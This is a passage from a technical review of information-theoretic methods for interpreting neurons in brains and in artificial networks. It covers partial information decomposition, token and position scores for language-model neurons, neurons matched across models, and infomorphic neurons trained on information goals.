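Sampling bias is a second concern. For single neurons, Koçillari and colleagues subtracted the information measured before the tone began, which must be spurious. To compare correct and incorrect trials, they averaged over 100 random subsets of correct trials, each the same size as the set of incorrect trials. This makes the bias similar in both conditions but does not remove it. If two neurons that are either active or silent carry no information about a target with two values, the bias formula gives the pair three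 times as much false information as each neuron, so a third of the joint information looks like net synergy. In incorrect trials, they measured shares of 0.30 for linked pairs and 0.38 for unlinked ones. Unless they also applied the subtraction to pairs, much of the synergy in incorrect trials may be an artefact.

Koçillari and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the 85 linked pairs to tell whether a pair's atoms came from correct or incorrect trials. It was 88% accurate using redundancy as a share of the joint information and 68% accurate using synergy as a share. Using both was no better than using redundancy alone. They conclude that redundancy supports correct decisions, perhaps because it helps information spread from one neuron to the next. But the classifier used values calculated over many trials, so it cannot predict what a mouse will do in a single trial.

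Using the stimulus as target also doesn't eliminate categories. The mice heard four tones, which the analysis merged into two categories. A neuron that fires only for the 7 kHz tone would look like an unreliable detector of low tones, just as the A-or-B unit looked like an unreliable dog detector to a researcher without a label for cars. The experimenter can fix this by using all four tones as the target, because the complete list of stimuli is known. This is an advantage over a list of concepts, but it works only for small sets of stimuli.

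### Other recordings, other targets

Cortical tissue in a dish receives no sensory stimulus, so researchers need a different target. *Correlated activity favors synergistic processing in local cortical networks in vitro* uses the future state of a receiving neuron as the target and the earlier activity of the neurons that send it signals as the sources. The study follows Williams and Beer's approach and accounts for the receiver's own past. It treats synergy as a measure of computation and, as its title indicates, links correlated activity to more synergy. The researchers measured correlation as mutual information divided by the smaller of the two neurons' entropies, so that neurons with higher entropy would not automatically appear more correlated.

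Calling this synergy "computation" is a strong interpretation, because the unit that merely added two Gaussian inputs also had 0.5 bits of synergy under several measures. The result also concerns how a neuron combines its inputs, not what it encodes about the outside world. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* stresses that what such an analysis means depends on how researchers assign the variables, including the time delay, the bin size, and whether the signals converge on one neuron or diverge from it.

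*Rank Order Coding* applies PID to pairs of retinal ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain, with the stimulus as target. The paper gives two reasons for using PID. The method distinguishes the stimulus from the responses, and it measures synergy and redundancy at the same time without negative values. The second reason holds for Williams and Beer's measure but not for every later one.

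The choice of measure also affects results for real neurons. Kay, Schulz and Phillips (2022), in *A Comparison of Partial Information Decompositions*, applied five decompositions to the same data from pyramidal cells, a common type of cortical neuron, with the cell's output as the target and its inputs as the sources. Two of the five gave much larger estimates of synergy and shared information than the others, along with a lot of unique misinformation. The methods agreed better on differences within the same neuron, so comparing one cell under two conditions is safer than interpreting a single estimate.

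Even undisputed amounts of redundancy and synergy would not identify the circuit that produced them. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, a study of mice in a maze that uses Bertschinger's definitions, notes that two neurons can be highly redundant because they respond to the same external variable or because they excite each other. Two neurons can be highly synergistic because they respond differently to the same variable or because they inhibit each other.

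### Dividing the information among stimuli

Mutual information gives one number for a whole set of stimuli. To learn what a neuron encodes without naming any categories, one could assign each stimulus *x* a value I(*x*) so that these values average to the mutual information.

There are infinitely many ways to do this. For the A-or-B unit, an older formula called the specific information, H(R) − H(R|*x*), gives every picture 0.811 bits. Another, the stimulus-specific surprise, is Σᵣ p(r|*x*) log₂ [p(r|*x*) / p(r)]. It gives 2 bits to a picture with neither a dog nor a car and 0.415 bits to every other picture. Both average to 0.811 bits.

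Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models*, narrowed the choice with four axioms:

- Completeness: the amounts average to the mutual information.
- Locality: if the neuron's response to one stimulus changes, or that stimulus becomes more or less common, the effect on sufficiently distant stimuli is negligible.
- Positivity: no stimulus receives a negative amount.
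- Additivity: the amount from two responses is the amount from the first plus whatever the second adds once the first is known.

Positivity and additivity together imply that further processing can't increase the information about any individual stimulus. Two of the older formulas break this rule. When Laquitaine and colleagues passed a simulated neuron's response to a second neuron that discarded the sign, the specific information rose for some stimuli, even though information was lost overall.

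All four earlier decompositions they examined also violate locality, because they depend on how common each response is across all stimuli, or on probabilities calculated from this. Suppose the A-or-B unit stops responding to pictures that contain only a car. Silence is now as common as firing, so the surprise assigned to pictures with neither object drops from 2 bits to 1, even though the unit responds to those pictures as before.

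Fisher information is local. It measures how sharply the probabilities of a neuron's responses change when the stimulus changes very slightly:

J(*x*) = E[(∂ log p(r|*x*) / ∂*x*)²],

where E is the average over responses. But Fisher information does not average to the mutual information, so it fails completeness. Laquitaine and colleagues repaired this by blurring the stimulus with Gaussian noise of variance γ, calculating the Fisher information about the blurred stimulus, and adding up the results over all amounts of blur:

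I_local(*x*) = ½ ∫₀^∞ E[J_γ(*x* + √γ · *z*)] dγ.

Here *z* is standard Gaussian noise, E is the average over it, and for a picture J_γ is summed over the pixels. As the blur increases from zero to infinity, the information between the blurred stimulus and the response falls from its full value to zero. At each level of blur, it falls at a rate equal to half the average Fisher information, so adding up the losses over all levels gives the full value. With little blur the formula measures sensitivity to fine differences between stimuli, and with more blur it measures sensitivity to coarser ones.

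For example, suppose the stimulus is drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, and the neuron's response is the stimulus plus noise of variance 1. For every stimulus, the Fisher information is 1 and I_local is 0.5 bits. The mutual information is also 0.5 bits. If the variance of the stimulus were 100, the Fisher information would still be 1, but I_local and the mutual information would both be 3.33 bits.

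No simple formula exists for the distribution of photographs or handwritten digits, so the method uses diffusion models, networks trained to remove noise from pictures. One model receives only the noisy picture, and another also receives the neurons' responses. The more the two models' restored values for a pixel differ, the more information the method assigns to that pixel. A fifth axiom, that a pixel unrelated to the response gets no information, determines this division among pixels.

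Laquitaine and colleagues tested the method on 49 simulated neurons, each responding to a small patch of a handwritten digit. Fisher information produced blobs centred on these patches. The new measure instead concentrated along the edges of the digits, where small changes to the picture have the largest effect on what one could reconstruct from the responses. They found similar results using natural images and a model of recorded retinal cells.

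This method nearly suits research without labels, since it requires a distribution of stimuli but no names for them. Its results depend on that distribution, so the same neuron can get a different map when the pictures change. They also depend on how one describes the stimulus, because the noise determines which pictures count as close together. Laquitaine and colleagues show that no measure satisfying locality can stay the same under every reversible re-description of the stimulus. They did not prove that their formula is the only one that satisfies the axioms.

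### From pixels to patterns

In a follow-up, *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information*, Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues (2026) replaced the amount for each pixel with directions, meaning patterns of change across the whole picture. They collected the blurred Fisher information into a matrix whose leading eigenvectors are the changes to a picture that contribute most to the information. The mutual information is half the average sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. They proved that the matrix is unique, up to an overall scale, given certain assumptions about how blurring shrinks the distances between stimuli.

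The method was applied to recordings from macaque monkeys looking at natural images, using the 50 most reliable neurons from each of two visual areas, V1 and V4. It requires the probability of every response to every picture, which no recording provides, so deep networks were first trained to predict the responses. Their predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.75 in V1 and 0.71 in V4. The leading patterns for V1 were small and edge-like, while those for V4, a later stage of visual processing, were broader. Ordinary Fisher information mostly produced patterns that looked like fine-grained noise in both areas.

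The patterns might still have come from the predicting network rather than the neurons, so Azeglio and colleagues trained a second network with a different architecture. Their method produced more similar patterns for two different architectures trained on the same brain area than for the same architecture trained on different areas. Fisher information gave the opposite result. A much simpler model made the Fisher patterns easier to interpret, but its predictions correlated with the real responses at only 0.20 in V1 and 0.13 in V4.

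The comparison is good evidence that the patterns reflect the recorded neurons. However, the patterns describe a group of 50 neurons, not any single neuron, and a person still has to look at a pattern and decide that it resembles an edge.

### Information that informs behaviour

A neuron may carry information that the animal never uses. Neuroscientists address this objection with intersection information, the part of a neuron's information about the stimulus that is also information about the animal's choice. If C is the choice, then

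intersection information = min[redundancy of S and R about C, redundancy of C and R about S].

*Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, a study of learning, calculates both terms the same way Bertschinger's measure does. The result can't exceed the neuron's information about the stimulus, its information about the choice, or the information that the stimulus and choice carry about each other.

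A case like the A-or-B unit shows why one term isn't enough. Suppose a mouse licks if the tone is low, if it has a spontaneous urge to lick, or both. The low tone and the urge each occur half of the time, independently of each other. A neuron that reflects only the urge carries no information about the tone. Yet under Bertschinger's measure, the tone and the neuron share 0.311 bits about the lick, just as the dog and the car did about the unit. The second term is zero because the neuron cannot share information about a tone it doesn't encode, so the intersection information is also zero.

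*MINT*, a software toolbox, applies intersection information to groups of neurons from a tone task like the one above. Koçillari and colleagues had used intersection information to select their neurons, which affects how to interpret their comparison of correct and incorrect trials. In correct trials, a low tone always goes with a lick and a high tone with none, so information about the tone is also information about the lick. In incorrect trials, the pairing is reversed. A neuron that fires only when a low tone and a lick coincide carries one bit about the tone in correct trials and nothing in incorrect ones, because it never fires in them. Selecting neurons for information about both tone and choice may favour such neurons. The loss of information in incorrect trials could then come from neurons responding to the combination of tone and lick, and would not show that weak encoding caused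 the mistakes.

Intersection information also can't show that the animal uses a particular neuron. Suppose a neuron copies the tone perfectly and the mouse chooses correctly 90% of the time. The intersection information is 0.531 bits whether the neuron controls the licking or has no connection to it, because the calculation uses only the probabilities of tone, response and choice. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter would have to change the neuron's activity and see whether the choice changes.

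### What is different in an artificial network

Some of these methods rely on the noise in biological neurons. In an ordinary artificial network, a unit's response to a given input never varies, so Fisher information about a continuous input is infinite wherever the unit responds to small changes. Laquitaine and colleagues suggest applying their method to the units and layers of deep networks, but this would first require adding noise and choosing how much. The method also requires a measure of distance between inputs. Adding a little noise to a picture gives a similar picture, but there is no equally obvious way to add noise to a word.

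Other difficulties of biological experiments disappear in artificial networks. A biological experiment provides few trials. Wibral and colleagues explain that researchers rely on repetition in time because they usually can't make enough copies of the neural system. Combining these trials assumes that the neuron behaves the same way each time. Learning or a gradual drift in the responses breaks this assumption, whereas a trained network with fixed weights stays the same. Biologists also record only some of the cells, so two neurons may seem linked because a third, unobserved one drives both, whereas researchers can record every unit in an artificial network.

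They can also use as many inputs as they can collect, though they don't always do so. *Interpreting Performance of Deep Neural Networks with Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) compares six image classifiers, taking pairs of neurons from a late layer and using the picture's class as the target. Models with a larger share of redundancy had steadier accuracy when the pictures were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded, and this relationship held without exception in the rankings on both datasets (rank correlation −1). The result seems to fit the finding that redundancy accompanies correct decisions in mice.

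But the paper sorts each neuron's activity into ten bins, and one of its datasets has 100 classes, which gives a table of 10,000 cells for each pair of neurons. If the pictures came from the standard ImageNet validation set, which has 50 per class, there were only 5,000 pictures. Sampling bias would then inflate synergy, especially in models whose activations spread over more bins. The formula in the paper is also MMI, although the text calls it I_min. Unlike the mouse experimenters, these researchers could check the ranking by running more pictures through the same networks.

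Intervention is also easier, because a researcher can set one unit to any value, leave everything else unchanged, and run the same input again. This would distinguish the neuron that controls the licking from the one that merely copies the tone, which intersection information cannot do.

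## Language-model neurons, with tokens and positions as target

In ordinary text, researchers always know which token a language model is reading, where that token is and which token comes next, so nobody has to annotate these variables.

### Position in the text

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied neurons in the feed-forward layers of OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These layers process each position separately. In OPT, their neurons replace negative values with zero, so a neuron is "on" if its activity is above zero and "off" otherwise.

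Suppose every text has *T* tokens. Let *f* be the fraction of all tokens for which a neuron is on, and *f*ₚ the same fraction at position *p*. The mutual information between the neuron's state and the position is

I(on/off; position) = (1/*T*) Σₚ [*f*ₚ log₂(*f*ₚ/*f*) + (1 − *f*ₚ) log₂((1 − *f*ₚ)/(1 − *f*))].

If a neuron is always on in the first half of the positions and always off in the second, then *f* = ½. Each position in the first half contributes log₂(1/½) = 1 bit through the first term, and each position in the second half contributes 1 bit through the second term. The average is 1 bit, the most an on/off variable can carry.

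Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if this information exceeded 0.05, and took such neurons to depend on position rather than content. Exceeding the threshold doesn't quite show this. A neuron that is on for 70% of tokens in the first half and 30% in the second carries 0.12 bits about position, which is above the threshold, although most of its 1 bit of entropy comes from something else. A neuron that is on only at the first four of 2,048 positions depends only on position, yet it carries just 0.02 bits, which is below the threshold. Neurons that respond only at the first few positions had prompted the search. Dividing the information by the neuron's entropy would give the first neuron a score of 0.12 and the second a score of 1. Sampling bias is not a problem here, since it adds only about 0.0015 bits with a million tokens and 2,048 positions.

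In models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, the most common positional neurons switch on and off repeatedly along the text. Ten of them in the second layer of the smallest model have similar patterns, shifted relative to one another, and together they cover every position. The larger models have no such neurons, and their positional neurons have coarser patterns, such as being on only before a certain point. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on absolute position. They also trained a small model without positional encoding, the signal that normally gives the network each token's position. It still developed positional neurons, but none that switched on and off repeatedly.

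These results are hard to carry over to newer models. OPT adds a code for the absolute position to each token, whereas rotary encoding, a common choice for long texts, represents relative distances (*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*, 2025). Rotary encoding complicates the analysis because the balance of attention between two tokens can change with their positions (*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, 2025). Most modern language models also use smooth activation functions (*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, 2025). Their neurons rarely output exactly zero, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off between on and off.

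### Dead neurons and token detectors

Voita and colleagues found that many neurons never activated on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. These "dead" neurons occurred only in the first half of the network, and in some layers of the largest model they made up over 70% of neurons. A dead neuron has zero entropy on the text used, so it carries no information about any target in that text, but it may respond to something too rare to have appeared.

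Many of the remaining neurons in that half detect particular tokens. A token detector had to respond to at least 95% of the occurrences of each of its tokens, and those tokens, at most five or so, had to account for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Most of them detect variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. No layer of that model detected more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detected over 10,000, so different layers mostly cover different tokens.

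Voita and colleagues also examined which next tokens each detector makes more or less likely. The "weather" detector promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80% of token detectors suppress the tokens that trigger them. A neuron can therefore promote very different tokens from the ones it responds to.

The version with 350 million parameters, unlike the others, had no dead neurons and no comparable specialisation. It is also the only one that normalises activity after each block, and Voita and colleagues conclude that such design details can affect how interpretable neurons are.

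### Token entropy and semantic entropy

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, replaced the yes-or-no definition of a token detector with a continuous score. For each token *d* in the vocabulary, let *p*_d be its share of the neuron's total activity over a large text. The token entropy is

H_token = −Σ *p*_d log *p*_d.

Token entropy is zero if all of a neuron's activity falls on one token, and it grows as the activity spreads over more tokens. For an on/off neuron, *p*_d is the probability that the current token is *d* when the neuron is on, so token entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the token given that the neuron is on.

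Unlike mutual information, token entropy ignores the information available when the neuron is inactive. A neuron that fires for one in a hundred occurrences of "cat" and for nothing else has zero token entropy, but it would not meet Voita and colleagues' definition. Token entropy also gives more weight to common tokens, because each token's share is based on the neuron's total activity for that token. If a neuron responds equally strongly to each occurrence of two tokens, but one is 99 times as common, its token entropy is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if the tokens were equally common.

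Now consider one neuron whose total activity is split equally between "cat" and "dog", and another whose activity is split equally between "cat" and "if". Both have

−½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit

of token entropy. Most people would say that the first neuron responds to pets and the second is polysemantic, but the formula contains only the shares, not what the tokens mean.

Semantic entropy is supposed to add the missing information. Takahashi and colleagues select the tokens to which a neuron responds strongly. For every pair of these tokens, they calculate the cosine similarity of the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens in the model. The similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They sort the similarities into 1,000 bins, weight each pair by how common its two tokens are, and calculate the entropy of the resulting histogram.

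However, this entropy measures how varied the similarities are, not how high. Suppose that all three tokens are equally common, and that "cat" has a similarity of 0.6 to "dog" and 0.05 to "if". The formula also pairs each token with itself, at a similarity of 1. For either neuron, half of the weight therefore falls into the bin for 1 and half into one other bin, so both have 1 bit of semantic entropy. If "if" is instead 99 times as common as "cat", the score of the "cat" and "if" neuron falls to 0.14 bits, and it appears more coherent than the pet neuron.

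The average similarity between different tokens would separate the two neurons, at 0.6 and 0.05. But it adds its own assumptions. Embeddings tend to place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "hot" and "cold" may count as nearly the same thing. Each token also has only one embedding, so "bank" is treated the same whether it refers to a river or to money.

Takahashi and colleagues used both scores to test a change in architecture. In all but the last two layers, their models keep only the 64 largest values of the hidden state at each position and set the rest to zero. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of this hidden state. The table shows averages for 24-layer models. They do not give the base of the logarithm for token entropy.

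| | Ordinary model | TopK models |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers, 8 to 9 near the output | 6 to 7 |
| Semantic entropy | 4.3 to 4.4 | 3.0 to 3.7 |

In the last two layers, where the restriction does not apply, both scores rose sharply. Sparse activity alone would not lower token entropy, because a neuron that switched on at random for 6% of tokens would have the same token entropy as one that was always equally active. The difference is therefore good evidence that the TopK coordinates respond to fewer tokens. It is weaker evidence that ordinary models lack selective neurons, because single coordinates of an ordinary hidden state have no special status, and their negative values do not fit a formula based on shares.

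The restriction also lowered the larger 24-layer model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 64% to 33%, although Takahashi and colleagues describe accuracy as largely on par. The scores helped them decide which coordinates to look at, but they still had to read a coordinate's strongest tokens and assign a label by hand, such as "work".

The target can also be the language of a text instead of the token. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) scores each neuron by how often it is active in each language, normalizes these rates to sum to one, and computes their entropy. Using rates instead of totals prevents languages with more text from counting for more. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead selects neurons whose responses to different groups of languages overlap little, which also distinguishes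 neurons for one language from neurons shared by several.

### Neurons matched across models

Another option is to compare a neuron with the neurons of a second model. If two independently trained models both develop a neuron with the same responses, those responses probably reflect something in the data. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for vision models, without semantic labels. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) extended it to language models with up to about 30 billion parameters.

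The researchers ran about 10 million tokens of text through both models. Different models often split text into different tokens, so the researchers divided the text only at boundaries that both tokenizers share and averaged each neuron's activity within each stretch. They calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated neuron. There is no minimum correlation, but chance matches are rare. When the researchers shuffled the positions in one model, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

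In one experiment, they compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point:

| Neurons per model | Matched neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Across model families, the number of matched neurons grows roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the number of neurons therefore yields only about 41% to 62% more matches.

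To score selectivity, Dravid and colleagues compared the direction in which each neuron pushes the model's output with the direction for every token in the vocabulary. This gives tens of thousands of similarities per neuron. The score is their excess kurtosis,

E[(*x* − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. It is zero for a bell-shaped distribution and rises if a few values lie far from the rest. For example, suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.5 with ten of 50,000 tokens, while the other similarities follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its excess kurtosis is 1.8. Without the ten exceptions, it would be zero.

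Dravid and colleagues found in three model families that, as models grew, the average score rose among matched neurons but stayed near zero among the others. This score is based on the tokens a neuron promotes, which may differ from those that trigger it, as with the "weather" detector. But the kurtosis of the neurons' activity before the activation function showed the same trend in Pythia and in a family of vision models. Neither score depends on whether the favoured tokens or inputs have anything in common, so a neuron that promotes "cat" and "if" can score as highly as one that promotes "cat" and "dog".

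Dravid and colleagues attribute the divergence to features competing for a limited number of neurons. Features differ in importance, and a network gains most when each of the most important ones has its own neuron. The rest share neurons, in combinations that differ from model to model. If one feature accounts for 90% of a neuron's variance, the neuron's expected correlation with its counterpart in another model is 0.9. If the feature accounts for only half of the variance, the expected correlation is 0.5. When the importance of the *r*-th feature falls as *r*^(−β), the number of matched neurons should grow as *N*^(1/β), where *N* is the number of neurons. The observed powers imply a β between about 1.4 and 2, but they do not test the theory without an independent measurement of β. The prediction that matched neurons become more selective is a better test.

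The theory assumes that models mix features in different ways. If two models both contained a unit for "dog or car", the two units would match perfectly and still be polysemantic. Matching also does not determine which categories to use. Dravid and colleagues point out that a unit for cats and dogs is monosemantic at the level of mammals and polysemantic at the level of species.

Still, matching can find useful neurons. Dravid and colleagues used one matched neuron to pick JavaScript out of a collection of code in six programming languages. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and completeness. An unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, close to the 0.06 of a random selection. The matching required no JavaScript examples, but the researchers needed another language model to label the neurons so they could tell which one to use.

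Switching off the 2,672 matched neurons among the 36,864 in a small Pythia model worsened its predictions much more than switching off the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers did. In Morcos and colleagues' image classifier, by contrast, more selective units tended to matter less. The comparison is not exact, because the Pythia neurons were chosen for recurring across models, not for their selectivity.

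### Entropy as a sign of memorisation

The variety in neurons' activity may reveal how a network solves its task, even without comparing that activity to tokens or positions. In *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022) measured the entropy of each neuron by binning its activations, and the mutual information between pairs of neurons with a nearest-neighbour estimator.

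Bansal and colleagues compared networks that learn a shortcut with networks that memorise individual examples. In one experiment, they coloured images of the digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red in a growing fraction of the training data, so that the network could classify by colour alone. A neuron that reflects only the colour has at most 1 bit of entropy, and two such neurons share that bit. Networks that relied more on the shortcut had lower entropy and higher mutual information between neurons. In another experiment, they shuffled some of the training labels, so the network had to memorise individual images. Entropy then rose and mutual information fell. They found the same patterns in a language model trained to classify film reviews.

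In these experiments, ranking the networks by average entropy or mutual information largely reproduced their ranking by accuracy on new data. The rank correlations were between 0.6 and 1, although each ranking contained only five networks. For a naturally occurring shortcut, using gender to predict a person's occupation, the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.60, depending on the measure of bias.

Neither measure needs labels, but to interpret them a researcher must either know which problem to expect or have a sound network for comparison, because shortcuts lower entropy and memorised examples raise it. The values also change with network size. Bansal and colleagues studied classifiers rather than models that generate text, and their averages describe whole networks or layers, so they don't show what any one neuron encodes.

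Later work on text-generating models mostly uses other methods. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons associated with memorisation or generalisation and shifts their activity to steer the model, but tests this on only two types of task. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) relates entropy to memorisation layer by layer, and *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measures memorisation for a whole model by how well it compresses data.

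### What tokens and positions leave out

A tokenizer's vocabulary is a list of categories. An algorithm builds it from the frequencies of character strings, so no person has to label anything, but the scores still depend on the list. A neuron that responds equally to four spellings of "weather" has a token entropy of 2 bits, the same as one that responds equally to four unrelated words. Merging the spellings into one token would lower the first neuron's entropy to zero, just as shortening the list of concepts tends to raise Knauer and Rodner's selectivity score.

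Token scores also miss context. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a neuron that fires on "and", "but" and "also" in the middle of a clause but not at clause boundaries. Its token entropy would reflect the three words but not their position in the clause. A neuron that fires on "bank" only in texts about rivers has zero token entropy, so it looks like a perfect detector of the word even though it responds to only one of the word's meanings. Voita and colleagues extended their analysis to sequences of two and three tokens, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion pairs, and the relevant context may lie much further back.

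Finally, scoring neurons one at a time cannot distinguish redundancy from synergy. If two neurons are both on in the first half of the positions and off in the second, each carries 1 bit about position and so does the pair, so the information is entirely redundant. If the second neuron is instead on in the first and third quarters, each still carries 1 bit, but the pair carries 2. Two neurons could also each be on half of the time at every position, but always be in the same state in the first half of the positions and in opposite states in the second. Neither would carry any information about position alone, so a threshold on single-neuron scores would discard both, even though the pair carries 1 bit.

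PID with position as the target would distinguish these cases, and text provides enough samples to apply it to pairs of on/off neurons. But the neurons that cover different quarters are another two-bit copy, so the redundancy measures would give different values for them, and probably also for the ten shifted neurons in OPT's smallest model.

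## Artificial neurons trained to combine their inputs in a chosen way

Tokens and positions lie outside the unit, so a researcher has to choose which ones to compare it with. The unit's own inputs are easier to obtain, since anyone who runs the network can record them without labeling them. PID can describe how the unit combines these inputs, with groups of them as the sources and the unit's output as the target. This description is hard to check because nobody knows in advance how an ordinary neuron combines its inputs. One group of researchers therefore chooses a mixture of PID atoms first and then trains a neuron to produce it.

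In 1994, Kay trained neurons on goals built from ordinary mutual information, but such goals can't control redundancy and synergy separately. Wibral, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Partial information decomposition as a unified approach to the characterization and design*, proposed using PID instead. Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, built working networks on this idea and called them infomorphic, because the information the neurons process shapes them.

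### How an infomorphic neuron learns

The neuron has receptive inputs, which carry the material to be processed, and contextual inputs, which guide the processing. This design is modeled on the pyramidal cell of the cortex, which receives the two kinds of signal on separate branches. The neuron computes a weighted sum of each group, R for the receptive inputs and C for the contextual ones. An activation function A combines the two sums, and the neuron fires (+1) with probability 1/(1 + e^(−A(R, C))) and otherwise stays silent (−1).

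The entropy of the output Y then has five parts:

H(Y) = redundant + unique to R + unique to C + synergistic + H(Y | R, C).

The last part is the randomness of the firing itself. The goal function G is a weighted sum of these five parts, and the researcher sets the weights. A positive weight rewards the neuron for a part and a negative weight penalises it. Training proceeds in steps:

1. The network processes a batch of inputs, and each neuron sorts its values of R and C into bins and counts how often each combination occurs.
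2. The neuron's own formula supplies the probability of firing for each combination.
3. These two tables give the atoms, and the atoms give G.
4. The neuron changes its input weights slightly in the direction that increases G.

Makkeh and colleagues used shared exclusions (I_sx) because step 4 requires a redundancy measure that changes smoothly with the probabilities. The rule is local, so each neuron uses only its own inputs and output. By contrast, backpropagation, the standard training method, passes an error calculated at the network's output back through all the layers.

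A small experiment of theirs shows how much the goal matters. The receptive input is an observation and the contextual input is a prediction of it. Both are +1 or −1, and they agree 80% of the time. Makkeh and colleagues rewarded synergy and both unique atoms and penalised redundancy, all with equal weight. Each of 25 neurons learned to fire for one of the two rare disagreements, such as an observation of +1 with a prediction of −1. For neurons without randomness, a direct calculation gives the following amounts in bits:

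| What the neuron does | Redundant | Unique to R | Unique to C | Synergistic | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the observation | 0.620 | 0.380 | −0.342 | 0.342 | −0.240 |
| Fires only for observation +1, prediction −1 | −0.058 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.195 | 0.586 |

The goal clearly favours the error detector, whereas a goal that rewarded only redundancy would favour the copying neuron. Both rows contain a negative atom, even though the second neuron does what its designers wanted.

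### Digits, bars and memories

Makkeh and colleagues tested two-input neurons on three tasks, and labels play a different part in each:

| Task | Receptive input | Contextual input | Mainly rewarded | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits | All 784 pixels | One element of the label | Redundancy | Yes, as an input during training |
| Separating bars | All 64 pixels | Outputs of the other 7 neurons | Information unique to R | None |
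| Storing patterns | One element of the pattern | Outputs of the other 99 neurons | Redundancy | No category, but each neuron receives its correct output |

For the digits, each of ten neurons learned whether a picture showed its assigned digit. Training rewarded redundancy because each neuron should pass on the information that the picture and the label share. Small rewards for the other three atoms kept the neurons from becoming inactive. During testing, the researchers set the contextual input, which had carried the label, to zero. Average accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 91.9% for logistic regression, a standard method. Logistic regression sets an upper limit here because the neurons compute the same function once the label is removed. Neurons for easily confused digits ended with less redundancy and more information unique to the picture, because they were responding to something in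 the pixels that did not match the label.

The bars experiment comes closest to measurement without labels. Each picture contained up to eight horizontal bars, each present independently with probability one half, so a picture carried 8 bits. The goal rewarded each neuron only for information about the picture that the other neurons' outputs did not provide. In 298 of 300 runs, each of the eight neurons encoded a different bar. In the other two runs, a pair of neurons encoded the same bar. Both neurons had low unique information and high redundancy, so the failure was detectable from these atoms without naming the bars.

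They did so only because the contextual sum happened to carry the relevant information. "Unique" here means absent from C, which is a single weighted sum of seven outputs. If a neuron's contextual weights were all zero, C would be constant and all the neuron's information about the picture would count as unique, even if its neighbour did exactly the same thing. Anyone who summarises inputs to keep the number of atoms small takes this risk.

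For the memory task, Makkeh and colleagues built a version of the Hopfield network, in which every neuron receives the outputs of all the others and the network settles into a stored pattern when it starts near one. They trained each neuron to get the same information from the other neurons' outputs as from the pattern itself, by rewarding redundancy between the two. With 100 neurons, the network stored 35 patterns, compared with 14 under the classical learning rule.

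Networks given 60 patterns failed to recall them reliably, even though their redundancy, the quantity the neurons were maximising, was still high. The information unique to the context C was negative and cancelled the redundancy, so the other neurons' outputs carried little information about a neuron's firing. A researcher who measured only the redundancy would have missed the failure, but the ordinary mutual information between C and the output would have revealed it.

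Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy maximization as a principle of associative memory learning in Hopfield networks*, raised the capacity from 0.35 patterns per neuron in the earlier infomorphic network to 1.59. They report that the most effective changes were removing the randomness during recall, fixing the weight of the teaching signal, and using a better optimiser. This capacity applies to networks that start from an intact pattern. Above about 0.8 patterns per neuron, both these networks and those trained with the competing methods could correct almost no errors.

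PID was not essential to this success. Neurons that maximised the plain mutual information between their output and the pattern element reached 1.62. Blümel and colleagues argue that this goal works because it increases redundancy indirectly, which explains the result well. They show that recall fails where redundancy gives way to information unique to the teaching signal.

They also searched for better weights and found two goals with capacities of 1.68 and 1.70. One penalises information unique to the teaching signal (weight −0.27), while the other rewards it (weight +0.48). Because such different goals lead to almost the same performance, one can't infer what a network's neurons are maximising from how well the network performs.

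### Three groups of inputs and eighteen atoms

Two groups of inputs are too few for a hidden layer, because if every neuron there is trained to encode what the picture and the whole label have in common, they all tend to encode the same thing. In *What Should a Neuron Aim For?*, Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024) therefore added lateral inputs from other neurons in the same layer. Each neuron now receives the feedforward input F (called receptive above), the context C and the lateral input L, again with one weighted sum for each.

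Three sources give 18 atoms. In the notation below, inputs within the same braces provide the information together, and if there are several groups side by side, each group provides it on its own.

| Atoms | Where the information is available |
|---|---|
| {F}{C}{L} | From each of the three inputs separately |
| {F}{C}, {F}{L}, {C}{L} | From either of two inputs, but not from the third |
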